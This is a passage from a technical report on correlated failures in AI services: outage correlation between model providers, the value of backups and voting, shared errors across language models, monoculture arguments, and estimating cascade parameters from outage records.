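The Herfindahl index H measures this effect directly. If N organisations use providers that are each down with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between any two providers' downtime, then

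Variance of the number down = N² q(1 − q) [H + ρ(1 − H)]

With one provider, H is 1 and the standard deviation is 9.9 organisations. With the four providers, H is 0.30, and the standard deviation is 5.4 if they fail independently or 6.1 if ρ is 0.1. An insurer or a regulator would value the smaller spread. A single organisation gains nothing from it, and so has less reason to pay for diversity.

### A backup for each organisation

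An organisation with a backup stops only when both providers are down. For two providers that are each down with probability q, the definition of correlation gives

P(both down) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

The first term is what independent failures would produce, and the second is the covariance. With q = 1 per cent:

| Correlation ρ | Both down | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9.5 |
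| 0.5 | 0.51% | 44 |
| 1 (no better than one provider) | 1% | 88 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two providers' outages makes their joint downtime eleven times as long as it would be if the outages were independent. When the first provider is down, the second is down too about 11 per cent of the time. This happens if roughly a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as an outage at a cloud service they both use.

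Adding a third provider that shares the same cause of failure would help little. All three would be down 0.10 per cent of the time, compared with 0.11 per cent for two, because the shared cause sets a minimum, as in the common-shock model. Moving one of the two providers to a separate cloud would help far more than adding a third.

If all 100 organisations have a backup and ρ is 0.1, the average number down falls from 1 to 0.11. This assumes that the providers still running have enough spare capacity for the work that moves to them.

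It also assumes that the switch works. Suppose it fails with probability u, perhaps because a password has expired or the backup account has a low rate limit. If the providers fail independently, the organisation is down with probability uq + (1 − u)q², which equals q² + uq(1 − q), the formula above with u in place of ρ. A backup that fails to start one time in ten therefore causes the same downtime as a correlation of 0.1 between the providers. If u and ρ are both 0.1, the organisation is down 0.20 per cent of the time. An organisation can't do much about its providers' correlation once it has chosen them, but it can reduce u by testing the switch.

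### How often providers are down together

The value of ρ for downtime depends on which two providers an organisation picks. On 3 September 2026, the coding tool Cursor went down and blamed outages at both Claude and Grok, according to 9to5Google. Having two suppliers helped Cursor little that day, because the same power fault in Memphis probably affected both. Notebookcheck (2026) concluded that two subscriptions protect a customer only if the services rely on different infrastructure.

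Most bad days seem to affect one provider alone. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* relays Ookla's count of the days in the first quarter of 2026 when complaints about a service exceeded ten times its own median. Claude had 39 such days, Gemini 7, Microsoft Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2. Even if every bad day at the other three coincided with one of Claude's, Claude would still have had at least 27 alone. But because the threshold depends on each service's median, a service that people complain about every day needs a much larger spike to reach it, so ChatGPT's two days don't mean that it was almost always up.

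The status-page figures from September give a rough estimate of ρ for one pair, ChatGPT and Claude. Over 90 days, ChatGPT was down for about 8 hours and Claude for about 13, so independent failures would have overlapped for about 3 minutes. The overlap on 3 September lasted 34 minutes. If that was the only one, ρ was about 0.05. This estimate rests on a single event in a period that ended the day after it, which biases it upwards. Any overlaps missing from the status pages would bias it downwards.

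More data would improve the estimate only slowly. If two providers fail independently and each is down 1 per cent of the time, their outages overlap for less than an hour a year, so one shared outage can change the estimate greatly. The problem is more extreme in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures have to be extremely rare, no feasible experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

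### Models that make the same mistakes

Failover doesn't protect against wrong answers, because the program switches providers only when the first one fails to respond. To catch a wrong answer, a second model has to run alongside the first and check its work or vote on the answer. The benefit then depends on how correlated the models' errors are, and that correlation can be high even if their outages are unrelated.

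The largest measurement comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

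| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | If models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they aren't values of ρ. If an agent uses a second model to check the first, a 60 per cent agreement rate means the check would miss six in ten of the cases where both are wrong. In the other four, the answers differ, and the agent could stop and ask a person.

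Buying models from different companies reduces their agreement on wrong answers only modestly. After adjustment for other features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and about 2 points more often on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. When two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts that they will choose the same wrong answer on about 74 per cent of the questions both get wrong. An organisation that picks the two best models therefore gets a pair whose remaining mistakes are unusually alike. Some pairs with no known connection made almost identical mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong.

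Similar errors also reduce the benefit of diversity between organisations. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues warned in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that the same people may be turned down everywhere if many decision-makers share components. Kim and colleagues simulated this with real résumés. Each firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms' decisions were independent, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). With the models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these shared rejections may be correct, since some applicants suit the job badly, but using different models did not give each applicant 20 independent chances.

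### Why separate models fail on the same tasks

Models can fail together without copying each other, because some tasks are hard for all of them. Suppose every model gets the same 90 per cent of tasks right and has an independent 50 per cent chance of failing each of the rest. Each model then fails on 5 per cent of all tasks, and any two models both fail on a quarter of the hard tasks, or 2.5 per cent of all tasks. If their failures were independent across all tasks, they would both fail on only 0.25 per cent. The correlation between their failures is about 0.47, even though their errors on any given task are independent.

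This reasoning goes back to a model by Eckhardt and Lee. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies it to software that one AI model writes and another checks. The chance that a flaw gets past both equals the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their rates across tasks. Ghanem argues that overlapping training data raises the covariance further, because both models learn the same idea of what normal code looks like. Models from different vendors are trained with different procedures, but usually on much of the same public text.

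Ghanem also points out that the checker doesn't have to be a language model. For the refund agent, a fixed rule that no refund may exceed the price of the order would catch a £4,000 refund for a £40 lamp, even if every model on the market approved it. The rule can't detect whether the lamp really arrived broken. A person could, but their check isn't independent if they read the model's verdict first.

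### How many independent opinions a group contains

When a system averages several models' estimates, correlation limits how much each extra model adds. Suppose N estimates have the same variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

With independent estimates it would be σ²/N. The effective number of independent estimates is therefore

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

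N_eff equals N when ρ is 0 and falls to 1 when ρ is 1. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a million models count as no more than two independent ones.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to agents that bet on the answers to questions. The errors of ten copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a correlation of 0.70, which makes the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one agent alone, a difference within the margin of error. Raising the number of agents to 40 didn't help.

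The correlation across four different model families was 0.40, so ten agents with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, did almost as well, lowering the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy and without a second supplier.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer. They compared the open Tulu 3 model before and after this step. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the version with 70 billion parameters. The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which probably inflates all these values, since models learn the same misconceptions from the same text.

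Larger commercial models don't look more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors, measured as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Leaving out the 27 per cent of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the result.

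Spiro compares these figures with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but part of the gap may come from the measure. All forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcomes, so uncertainty about those outcomes is enough to make the errors correlate. Two forecasters who answer 50 per cent to every question have an error correlation of 1, although neither has a bias. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions and use the same measure. The models are also several generations old.

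Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to tell in advance which models fail together. Their method uses file compression:

1. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts.
2. They compressed answers from two models separately and then joined together. If the joined file is hardly longer than one of its parts, the two models write in similar patterns.
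3. They repeated this with the characters shuffled, and removed the part of the similarity that comes only from using the same characters equally often.
4. They then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, beyond what chance would produce.

On all ten benchmarks, pairs that differed more on the compression measure had fewer shared failures. The excess in shared failures fell 48 per cent, from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Differences in meaning, the more obvious thing to compare, barely predicted shared failures (the corresponding figures were 0.141 and 0.139).

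The association was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after adjustment for accuracy and meaning. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou left open whether a system built from dissimilar models works better. Still, a company could run this test on its two candidate models without access to their weights or training data.

Their set-up also shows that correlated outages are separate from correlated mistakes. They reached 29 of their 38 models through OpenRouter, so an outage at that gateway would have stopped most of the data collection, however different the models' mistakes were.

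### Three programs and a vote

Software engineers used diversity to guard against failures long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If versions fail independently and each fails on 1 per cent of inputs, two or more of three versions fail together on only 0.03 per cent of inputs.

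*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment, and then ran on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and the least reliable was right 99 per cent of the time.

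But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed. Versions from both universities shared faults, which came mostly from subtle points of geometry. Several programmers, for instance, overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults involved more than one version.

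In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the same kind of entry test. Two or more versions failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents made the same mistake, computing the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

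Voting helped anyway. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three:

| | Single versions | Groups of three with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million cases | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting greatly reduced the average number of failures, but had a much smaller effect on the chance of having any fault. One very bad version accounted for more than half of the single versions' average, and two sound partners can always outvote it. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but not the common ones, and the groups that still failed did so about 416 times on average, mostly because two of their three members had the same fault.

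The result applies only partly to agents. Ron and colleagues tested faults in finished programs, and note that they did not test outages or other temporary failures. Voting also requires more than one supplier to be up. If an agent pays a refund only when two models agree, and each model is down 1 per cent of the time, the agent is down about 2 per cent of the time. With two votes out of three, it is down only 0.03 per cent of the time if the providers fail independently, but it makes three times as many calls as it would with one model.

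### What diversity costs

The main cost of N-version programming used to be writing the program N times. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. Running an agent on two providers has other costs, which cheaper code only partly reduces.

A second model needs its own prompts, tool descriptions and tests, and somebody has to repeat the tests whenever either provider changes its model. Even the same open model behaves differently at different hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that some hosts were slow on fewer than 0.3 per cent of requests and others on nearly 5 per cent. Some hosts returned error messages with a success code, so a program that fails over only when it receives an error code would not switch.

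Switching suppliers can itself go wrong. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) triggered 750 failovers in the middle of conversations. A gateway that passed on the whole conversation kept the context 99.2 per cent of the time, while one that passed on only the last message almost never did. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of the first gateway, a kind sold by the company Pandey and Singh work for, because the baseline discarded the history by design. By their own description, a gateway like LiteLLM forwards the identical request, which normally contains the whole conversation.

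The stress test, with 100 conversations running at once, exposed two faults that a test with one conversation would miss. Simultaneous failovers corrupted the gateway's shared records, and retries at fixed intervals locked customers out of the backup, which had a strict rate limit. Randomizing the pauses between retries and making them progressively longer solved the second problem.

*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes gateway faults that health checks miss because the gateway still reports success. In one, pieces of a streamed answer got mixed up and corrupted the instructions to a tool. A fault like that could make a refund agent pay the wrong amount or the wrong customer. The gateway can also stop working. A gateway that is down 0.1 per cent of the time nearly doubles the downtime of a pair of providers with ρ = 0.1, from 0.11 to 0.21 per cent. Knight and Leveson had already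 noted that redundancy can lower a system's reliability by adding components.

A weaker second model costs little if it works only during outages. Suppose the best model completes 95 per cent of tasks and the second 85 per cent:

- If the second model takes over only when the first is down, the agent loses 10 percentage points of quality during 1 per cent of the time, or 0.1 points overall.
- If the two share all the work equally, the agent loses 5 points all the time. A backup can't repay that, because outages cost at most about 1 point.
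- If the second model always handles 2 per cent of the work, the loss is 0.2 points. In return, the company finds out within hours if the backup stops working.

Sending customers' data to more providers increases the risk of a leak, because an attacker needs to breach only one of them. If each provider has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking the data it handles, a company that sends data to three has about a 3 per cent chance of a leak each year. A backup provider that receives no data until an outage adds less risk, though its access keys can still be stolen.

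### The monoculture argument

Critics of shared algorithms often borrow the idea of monoculture from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every field has the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a shock that hits all its users at once.

In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list. A firm can use its own ranking or one from an algorithm, which is slightly more accurate but gives both firms the same list. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always a level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better using it whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

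For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 60 per cent of the time.

| Choice | Average value of a firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Both use their own rankings | 1.241 each |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 1.277 for that firm, 1.229 for the other |
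| Both use the algorithm | 1.236 each |

A firm gains by switching, from 1.241 to 1.277 if the other firm has not switched and from 1.229 to 1.236 if it has, so both switch and end up slightly worse off. They do worse because the shared list gives whichever firm hires second no new information. If the list wrongly ranks a poor candidate second, the second firm hires that candidate, a mistake it might have avoided with a separate ranking.

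The loss in this example is only about 0.5 per cent, and it arises only when organisations compete for the same limited resource. It could affect purchasing agents that bid for the same stock of lamps, but not refund agents, because one retailer's good decision doesn't prevent another retailer from making a good one.

Raghavan has since defended monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make three replies to the argument about lost information. First, the models that favour diversity assume independent errors. They call this assumption implausible, and the measurements by Kim and colleagues support that objection. Second, firms free to look for their own information will do so when it benefits them. The best possible outcome is then at most twice as good as the actual one, and the gap is usually much smaller. Third, one shared system can combine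 many algorithms. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, such an ensemble selected better candidates than separate algorithms did, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst.

They also reject the claim that sharing leaves more people without work, arguing that the number of jobs stays the same. They are more worried that a shared system may never try options it has wrongly rated low, so nobody finds out that those options were good.

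These replies concern the quality of decisions. An ensemble that everyone uses would still be one service, and an outage would stop all its users at once. The strongest argument that monoculture can be accurate therefore depends on everyone sharing one service, which is also the arrangement that makes outages most widespread.

### One well-defended supplier

A company could spend its money on one excellent supplier rather than on a backup. One system is easier to inspect, as Hedden and Raghavan note, and its users share the cost of securing it. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, none of the 11 versions from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry test failed in a million cases. Any one of them would have done better than the average group of three. But finding that out took a million tests against a trusted reference program, and few companies have such a program for their own tasks.

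For downtime, the backup formula gives a break-even point. The alternative is two ordinary providers that are each down 1 per cent of the time:

| How good the backup is | Downtime with the backup | How much more reliable a single supplier must be |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1, the switch always works | 0.11% | 9 times |
| ρ = 0.1, the switch fails 1 time in 10 | 0.20% | 5 times |
| ρ = 0.1, the switch fails half the time | 0.55% | 1.8 times |

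On the status pages in September, Claude's downtime was less than twice ChatGPT's. A difference of that size justifies using the better supplier alone only if the backup would fail about half the time. An organisation that won't test its backup may therefore do nearly as well by choosing a single supplier carefully. For one that does test, neither provider's record is nearly good enough to make the backup unnecessary.

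A backup can also be a different kind of system. Notebookcheck recommends a small model that runs on the customer's own hardware, which is weaker than the large models but keeps working when the cloud or the internet connection fails. For refunds, the backup could be a simple queue that a person works through.

The table compares these arrangements for a single organisation, except in the first row.

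| Arrangement | Against an outage at the provider | Against an outage at its cloud | Against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different organisations use different providers | Makes a total stop rarer; average loss unchanged | The same, if the providers use different clouds | Slightly fewer organisations make the same mistake |
| Same model from a second host | Yes, if the switch works | Only if the second host uses another cloud | No, if the fault is in the model |
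| Second provider as a backup | Yes, if the switch works and there is headroom | Only if the backup uses another cloud | No, because the backup isn't consulted |
| Two models that must agree | No, downtime roughly doubles | No | Yes, except for mistakes they share |
| Two votes out of three models | Yes, for one provider at a time | Only if no two use the same cloud | Yes, except for mistakes that two share |
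| Small model on the organisation's own hardware | Yes, at lower quality | Yes, if the agent's program runs there too | No, unless it also checks answers |
| Fixed rules on what the agent may do | No | No | Yes, for the errors they cover |

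## Calibrating the models with records of past outages

The comparison of backups assumed that each provider is down 1 per cent of the time and that ρ, the correlation between two providers' downtime, is 0.1. Calibrating a model means replacing such round numbers with estimates from records. The models of agent cascades need five main quantities.

| Quantity | What it determines | Record that could supply it | Main gap |
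|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate and duration | Hours each supplier is down | Status pages and incident reports | Companies judge their own outages |
| Size distribution | How much worse the largest outage is than a typical one | Counts of customers or complaints | Nobody counts the organisations affected |
| Propagation rate λ | Whether failures die out or multiply | Start times and causes of linked failures | Companies rarely publish causes |
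| Headroom α | How much displaced work the survivors can carry | Providers' logs of load and capacity | Providers keep them private |
| Correlation ρ | What a backup is worth | Times when both suppliers were down | Overlaps are rare |

Headroom is the easiest of these for a provider to measure, because it can run a load test, but the hardest for anyone else. Outsiders can only estimate limits, and they need traffic figures to do so. If a provider takes on 15 per cent more traffic during a rival's outage and still answers normally, its α was at least 0.15 at that hour. If it fails at 30 per cent more, α was below 0.30. Planning documents are a poor substitute for traffic figures, since the defect behind Microsoft's email outage made the true α smaller than the planned one.

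For size distributions and λ, power engineers have better data than anyone who studies AI services, and their methods carry over.

### Fitting the size of rare, large outages

Most blackouts are small, but a few are so large that they account for much of the total harm. Their sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, unlike adult heights, which cluster around an average. The best-known heavy-tailed distribution is the power law, in which the chance that an event is larger than x is proportional to x^−(γ−1). Very large events are more common when the exponent γ is smaller.

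Researchers used to identify power laws by plotting the data on logarithmic axes and looking for a straight line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed that this is unreliable, because samples of 100 from quite different distributions can all look straight. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose x_min, the size above which the power law might hold. For each candidate, fit the law to the larger events and find the biggest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. Keep the candidate with the smallest gap.
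2. Estimate the exponent from the n events of at least that size, with γ = 1 + n/[ln(x₁/x_min) + … + ln(xₙ/x_min)].
3. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law, repeat the fit on each, and count how many match their own fit worse than the real data match theirs. If 10 per cent or fewer do, reject the power law.
4. Compare the law with alternatives, such as the exponential and the log-normal (in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve). Calculate how probable the data are under each, and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

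Suppose five outages stop 100, 200, 200, 400 and 1,600 organisations, and x_min is 100. The natural logarithms of each size divided by x_min add up to 5.55, so γ = 1 + 5/5.55 = 1.90. Without the largest outage, γ would be 2.44.

Clauset and colleagues applied the method to 211 US blackouts between 1984 and 2002. The average blackout cut off about 254,000 customers and the largest 7.5 million. A power law with an exponent of 2.3 ± 0.3 fitted the roughly 59 blackouts that cut off 230,000 customers or more. It passed the third step easily, since 62 per cent of the artificial data sets had a worse fit. But the fourth step could not distinguish it from a log-normal, or even from an exponential, under which giant blackouts almost never happen. Clauset and colleagues rated the support for a power law as moderate.

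The range of ± 0.3 sounds small, but it matters a great deal for the largest events. In August 2003, the year after the data end, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. That is perhaps 20 million customers, if one account serves two or three people. The fitted law gives these intervals between blackouts of that size, with x_min held at 230,000:

| Exponent γ | Average size of a blackout above x_min | One blackout of 20 million customers or more every |
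|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | No finite average | 30 years |
| 2.3 | 1.0 million customers | 110 years |
| 2.6 | 0.6 million customers | 410 years |

Nineteen years of national records therefore leave the frequency of the worst blackouts uncertain by more than a factor of ten, even if the power law is right. The error could be larger if the power law is wrong, because, as Clauset and colleagues warn, two distributions can fit the observed events equally well but give enormously different predictions for larger ones.

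### Estimating λ from the order of failures

A size distribution doesn't show how the large events grew. For that, Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, used ten years of records from a North American utility. The records give the minute at which each of 8,864 automatic power-line outages began. The method needs only those times:

1. Sort the outages by start time.
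2. Start a new cascade whenever more than an hour has passed since the last outage, because operators usually finish their response within an hour.
3. Within a cascade, start a new generation whenever more than a minute has passed, because automatic protection finishes acting within a minute.
4. Divide the number of outages in each generation by the number in the generation before. The result is λ for that step.

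| Generation | Outages, all cascades together | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,254 | |
| 2 | 1,143 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 434 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 227 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 155 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 95 | 0.61 |

In later generations λ levels off at about 0.75, though the counts there are small. The average over all outages is only 0.29 because most cascades stop at once, so it understates the risk once a cascade is under way. If λ stayed at 0.29, each outage would lead to an average of 1.4 outages in total, including itself, compared with four if λ stayed at 0.75. A grid that has already lost several lines is weaker, so the next loss does more damage, as in the coupled networks that thin out before they collapse. Dobson and Carreras calculated that if engineers can reduce λ at only one step, reducing it at an early step does the most to prevent long cascades.

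Dobson's *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (2018) extended the record to 14 years and 6,687 cascades. The chance that a cascade has exactly k generations is nearly proportional to 1/k³. Overall, 0.5 per cent of cascades reach ten generations or more, but during storms 3.7 per cent do.

The storm figure also shows a weakness of the method, which uses the order of failures and ignores their causes. If wind brings down two lines twenty minutes apart, the method counts the second failure as a child of the first. A common cause that lasts for hours therefore inflates λ, and a model calibrated this way would lead planners to add spare capacity where they needed sturdier lines.

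Calibration also takes a lot of data. Dobson found that about 1,000 cascades are enough to estimate the share of large ones to within a factor of 1.5. For this utility, that is about two years of records. (Dobson gives 1.3 years, apparently by dividing by the number of outages per year instead of cascades.) By the same rule, with 50 cascades the chance that a cascade lasts ten or more generations could be anywhere from roughly 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 35.

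For AI services, the calculation might start from a log like this one, in which the times are invented. An hour without failures still ends a cascade, but a new generation now starts after a gap of more than five minutes, because status pages record times less precisely than relays on a power line.

| Day | Services that fail, with start times | Failures in each generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 09:00, B 09:12, C 09:14, D 09:40 | 1, 2, 1 |
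| 2 | A 14:00 | 1 |
| 3 | C 11:00, D 11:03 | 2 |
| 4 | B 16:00, A 16:20 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | D 10:00 | 1 |

Six of the ten failures are in a first generation and four come later, so the average λ is 4/10 = 0.4. If the gap is 15 minutes instead of five, B and C join A's generation on the first day, only two failures come later, and λ falls to 0.2. If an investigation finds that a shared login service failed on the first day and stopped all four, their failures that day belong in one generation whatever their times. With the original five-minute gap, only the failure of A on day 4 is then a child, and λ is 0.1.

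Dobson and Carreras doubled their time gaps and found that λ hardly changed. The AI example is more sensitive to the gaps because it has so few failures. Real status pages would add errors, since two accounts of one outage can differ by 15 minutes. Estimating λ for AI services requires knowing what caused the failures as well as when they happened.

A single λ may also be too simple when different kinds of failure cause one another, as when a slow model leads to retries that stop a gateway. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, replaced λ with a table of how many failures of each type, on average, one failure of any given type causes. With three types, the table has nine numbers to estimate, so the method needs even more data.

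### What status pages record

Most evidence on AI outages comes from the providers' own status pages. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected every report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published up to August 2024, covering eight services in total.

Half of the incidents at Anthropic's API ended within 0.77 hours, but the average length was 2.81 hours. At OpenAI's API the figures were 1.23 and 2.56 hours. A few very long incidents raise the averages. More than 90 per cent ended within ten hours, while 6 to 8 per cent took over a day. A model that gives every outage the average length would therefore miss both the many short ones, which an agent can wait out, and the few that exhaust a backup.

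Even the basic question of how often a provider is down has several answers. These are for Anthropic's API between July 2023 and August 2024:

| Definition of "down" | Hours | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| An incident is open (80 incidents of 2.81 hours on average) | 225 | 2.2% |
| The page records an outage | 28 | 0.28% |
| The same, with partial outages counted at 30 per cent | 8 | 0.08% |

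The highest figure is about 27 times the lowest. All 25 outages were partial, and the usual formula for status pages counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes of downtime. This makes sense for an average customer but understates downtime for one whose requests all failed. OpenAI warns on its status page that its figures average over all customer tiers, models and error types, and that an individual customer's availability may differ. The first definition overstates downtime, because an incident stays open while engineers check that the repair holds.

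Chu and colleagues also counted days on which two services both had an outage. They saw no correlation between different providers and concluded that customers can use one provider as a backup for another. Their counts support this for the two APIs, which matter most to agents. OpenAI's API had an outage on one of the 25 days when Anthropic's did, and chance would produce about 1.8 such days. The evidence is less clear for the two chatbots. ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of Claude's 29 outage days, compared with about 3 expected by chance, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.11 when outages are counted by day. Part of the excess probably arises because both companies have more incidents on weekdays, and two outages on the same day need not overlap. With counts this small, a ρ of zero and a ρ of 0.1 are both reasonable assumptions for that period.

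The companies write their own incident reports, which leave out much of what a cascade model needs. Only 6 per cent included a post-mortem explaining what had gone wrong. Reported start times also lag behind the trouble. On 10 April 2024, user complaints about ChatGPT rose at around 17:30, but OpenAI recorded the incident as starting at 17:56. Chu and colleagues reply that operators can hardly hide widespread outages, because these draw so much attention. That argument is good for large chatbot outages but weaker for API faults that return wrong answers and for gateway faults that health checks miss, such as those Pandey and Singh described.

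The registry in *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) is newer and broader, covering 30 providers. For 17 companies that run foundation models, Wu collected 5,291 status reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and merged duplicates, which left 3,085 incidents. Counting the raw reports would have overstated the number of incidents by 72 per cent. Of the 3,085 incidents, 709 affected developers and lasted between one hour and one day, for a total of 2,586.5 hours, or about 1 per cent of the time per company. The round figure used for the backup calculations is therefore about right as an average, although companies differ widely. The registry relies on status pages and post-mortems, so it has the same bias as they do.

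Companies' internal records describe causes better. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 severe incidents in cloud services that run language models. Its categories are faults in infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. People who classified the incidents separately agreed closely, which suggests that providers could label causes consistently if they published them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) compares such incidents with those of other cloud services. But each provider sees only its own side of a failure, so even a perfect internal record can't show what customers' agents did next.

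### Surveys, complaints and effects on users

The Uptime Institute, a research firm, surveys data-centre operators every year about their outages. Operators know about power and cooling faults that never reach a status page, so the surveys are useful for estimating the relative frequency of causes. But operators answer from memory, and those who had a bad year may choose not to take part. The answers also don't include outage start times, so they can't be used to estimate λ or ρ.

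Downdetector counts complaints from users, so its data are independent of the companies. According to Gioino, its US and UK data show that large outages have become rarer since about 2022, excluding the pandemic years. For AI services, however, ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Ookla's count of days with unusually heavy complaints about four AI apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

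The two trends can both be true. Until recently, few AI services would have reached Downdetector's threshold for a large outage, 50,000 US complaints in a day, while the count for AI apps compares each app with its usual level. An increase in users raises the number of complaints even if the service fails no more often. Users also blame the service they can see. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites an analysis of the February 2026 outage in which Cloudflare mistakenly withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses. The analysis found that customers might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source. Agents don't file complaints, so if ten thousand purchasing agents stop at three in the morning, Downdetector may register nothing until people arrive at work.

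None of these records measures how much work users lose. Wu measured this for one group, the operators of automated trading programs on the blockchain Ethereum, which publicly records when operators release new programs and when existing programs trade. On a day when AI coding services were disrupted for eight hours, the number of operators who released a new trading program fell to 67 per cent of normal. It was 66 per cent two days later and rebounded on the third day. Trading by existing programs didn't change.

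So an AI outage stopped about a third of releases, and at least some of those came out later. Ordinary software that the operators had written with AI kept running without it. An outage would disrupt the refund agent more, because it needs the model for every request. A map that joins an organisation to a provider with one link would not distinguish these two cases. Studies like Wu's could show which links are critical, at least where users leave a public trace of their work.

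### Five outages compared

The records of the largest recent outages of shared services have little in common. The causes and times in the table for the first three come from the accounts that CrowdStrike, Amazon and Cloudflare published afterwards. Haranas quotes Google's report on the London outage, and Millward (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*, gives details by region for the strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

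| Outage | Cause | How it spread | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software crashed Windows | Computers downloaded it automatically | 78 minutes until withdrawal, days of repair | About 8.5 million computers |
| Amazon's cloud, October 2025 | Two copies of a program clashed and deleted a database's addresses | Through services that needed the database, then by overload | About 14.5 hours | Northern Virginia region and its customers worldwide |
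| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An oversized configuration file crashed the software that handles traffic | The network copied the file to all its machines | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all | Websites worldwide, including ChatGPT and X |
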